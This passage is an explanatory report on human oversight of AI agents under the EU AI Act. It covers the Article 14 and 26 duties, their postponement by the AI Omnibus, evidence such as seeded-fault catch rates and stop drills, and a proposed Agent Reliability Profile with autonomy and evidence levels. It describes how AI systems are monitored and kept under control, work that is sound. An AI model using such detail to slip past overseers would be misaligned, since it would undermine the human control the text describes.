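The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

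These duties don't apply yet because the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. For systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education and credit assessment, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products such as machinery and lifts, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

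The refund fleet probably isn't high-risk, because Annex III's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. An AI tool that scored the supervisors might be high-risk, since the annex also covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. If the fleet did fall under the Act, deleting the full text of traces after two months could breach the six-month rule.

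*Article 14 at runtime*, a post by a member of a forum on a European Commission website, argues that evidence of effective oversight of agents has to cover each consequential action. The log should show whether the system allowed the action, refused it or sent it to a person, and why. According to the post, a log that nobody reads or a dashboard of monthly averages doesn't satisfy Article 14. The post isn't official guidance, and its discussion promotes a particular open-source tool. Its most useful point is that such logs are evidence for an assessment of oversight but don't settle whether the oversight is effective.

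| What the law requires | Evidence the refund company could offer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| People can notice faults | Share of seeded faults caught, by type | Whether they catch unfamiliar faults |
| People stay aware of automation bias | Catch rates with the agent's answer shown and hidden | How much bias is acceptable |
| People can override the system | Share of interventions that altered the result | Whether they intervene often enough |
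| People can stop the system | Times and failures from stop drills | Whether they would recognise the moment |
| Overseers have competence, authority and support | Training, permissions and time per case | Whether these are enough for hard cases |

An approval log alone would support very little of this, as the Cigna case showed. The Act sets no minimum catch rate, so a company that catches 60% of seeded faults can't know in advance whether an authority will accept that. But it can at least show which faults it misses and what it has done about them.

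### A reliability profile that can fail

In a working draft from September 2026, Hsu and colleagues propose a more specific document for financial firms, the Agent Reliability Profile. It makes a short, testable claim about one deployed agent system, covering how independently the system works, in what setting, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. The claim expires after a set period (one month in the draft's two examples) or when something important changes.

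The draft defines five levels of autonomy, and the boundary between T2 and T3 depends on human review. At T2, a person approves every material action, while at T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain. A company can't claim T2 just because its software requires approval. If the log shows that people accept proposals by reflex, the system counts as T3, and the company has to show that its handovers work.

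The refund company might describe payments above 500 as T2, since every one waits for a supervisor. To support that, it would need review times, edits, rejections and seeded-case results for those payments specifically. If supervisors were approving them without reading them, the company would have to describe the agents in the profile as more independent than it intended.

Evidence strength also has three levels. At Level 1, the company compiles its own documents and settings. At Level 2 it runs tests, and at Level 3 an independent assessor runs them. Each of the four parts of the claim gets its own level, and the lowest becomes the overall level, so independently tested payment limits could not make up for human approval supported only by documents.

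The proposal has not been tested in the field, and firms have an incentive to choose a flattering classification. The draft also gives no threshold for when quick approvals become reflexive. Among other questions, it leaves open which log patterns show careful review and whether complacency tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. The refund company could begin to answer the second question by checking whether supervisors who miss more seeded faults also approve more of the wrong payments that complaints later reveal.
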